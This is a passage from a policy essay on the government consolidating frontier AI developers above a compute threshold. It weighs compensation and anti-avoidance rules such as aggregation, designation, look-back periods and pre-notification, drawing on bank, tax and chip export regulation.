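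Supporters of consolidation can reply that fair compensation would solve much of the problem. If the government paid the full $20 billion, the startup in the example would again be worth $2 billion, and its owners would have no financial reason to stay below the line. The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation, normally market value, for property it takes. A generous, predictable price could even encourage investment by guaranteeing a buyer.

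Compensation is a good reply for companies that the government buys, but a lab's market value is hard to establish when it has no sales, and announcing a takeover would change the price. A company that the government only forbids to train might receive nothing, because American courts seldom treat a restriction on business as a taking. If the government paid too much, startups would try to cross the boundary in order to be bought. Compensation also does little for founders who want to keep control.

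### Rules against avoidance

Lawmakers have several ways to make avoidance harder, and each gives officials more to decide.

| Rule | Avoidance it would stop | Developer it could include by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | One lab divided into several companies | A startup that shares an investor with a large lab but none of its technology |
| Designation | A strong model trained just below the line | A company whose work officials misunderstand or dislike |
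| Look-back period | Spending or training moved to another year | A lab that has given up frontier work |
| General anti-avoidance rule | Schemes that nobody predicted | A lab that trained a smaller model for good technical reasons |

Officials need the least judgment when they group companies by majority ownership, but many AI companies work together without owning each other. Casper and colleagues suggest treating several legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer. This would stop two companies from each training part of a model and reporting half the compute, but companies without a contract between them might still count as separate. If officials could also infer partnerships from shared staff or friendships between founders, they would catch more disguised partnerships, but they would also include companies that merely hire from each other.

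The bank rules show how much the effect of a look-back period depends on its wording. A bank could have assets of $12 billion at the end of each of the first three quarters and $9.9 billion at the end of December. The cap on debit card fees would not apply, because it uses year-end assets. The stress-test rule would apply, because it uses the four-quarter average, about $11.5 billion. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would not supervise the bank, because its supervision depends on the lowest of the four figures.

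An average is the hardest of these to manipulate with a brief change, and a consolidation could use one for spending or revenue. For compute, officials could add up a developer's runs over three years, which would catch a lab that divided one large project into stages. The total would also catch a university that had done 30 unrelated runs of 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which together exceed 10^26, unless officials could decide which runs belonged to the same project.

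Under a general anti-avoidance rule, officials ignore an arrangement whose main purpose is to escape the law. American tax law has had a version since 2010, which generally disallows a tax benefit unless the transaction changes the taxpayer's position in a meaningful way apart from tax and has a substantial purpose other than saving tax. Tax officials applying this test can examine prices and profits, but an AI official would have to decide why a lab chose a smaller training run. Under a strict threshold, an official could have treated OpenAI's smaller training run for GPT-5 as avoidance, although the likely reason was new reasoning methods.

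Whether designation does more good than harm depends partly on how many developers below the line can do frontier work. Suppose there are 20 such developers and officials judge each one correctly 80 percent of the time. If five are capable, officials would on average designate four of them and three of the others. Using the invented harms from the earlier absorption example (100 for each wrongful exclusion and 50 for each wrongful inclusion), designation would avoid 400 units of harm and cause 150. If only one is capable, it would on average avoid 80 units and cause 190. Officials should therefore designate a developer only when they have specific evidence about it, not just because it is close to the threshold.

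Uncertainty also harms developers that officials never designate. Companies told the Commerce Department that its 2022 chip rule relied on the word "operations" without defining it, and in the 2023 rule the department agreed that the calculation was ambiguous and rewrote it. The department also refused to give six months' notice of new rules, because Chinese buyers could have stockpiled equipment in the meantime. A government planning a consolidation would also have to decide how much notice to give. Labs could use a long notice period to rearrange their companies or publish their weights, but a short one would leave honest developers little time to work out whether they were covered.

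The 2023 chip rule also contains a milder measure that a consolidation could copy. Exporters have to notify the government before they send certain chips just below the main limit to China, and officials have 25 days to decide whether they need a license. An AI law could similarly require developers to declare any planned run between, say, 3 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, while leaving them independent. Officials would learn who was working near the threshold before they designated anyone, and a developer included by mistake would be delayed by 25 days rather than absorbed.
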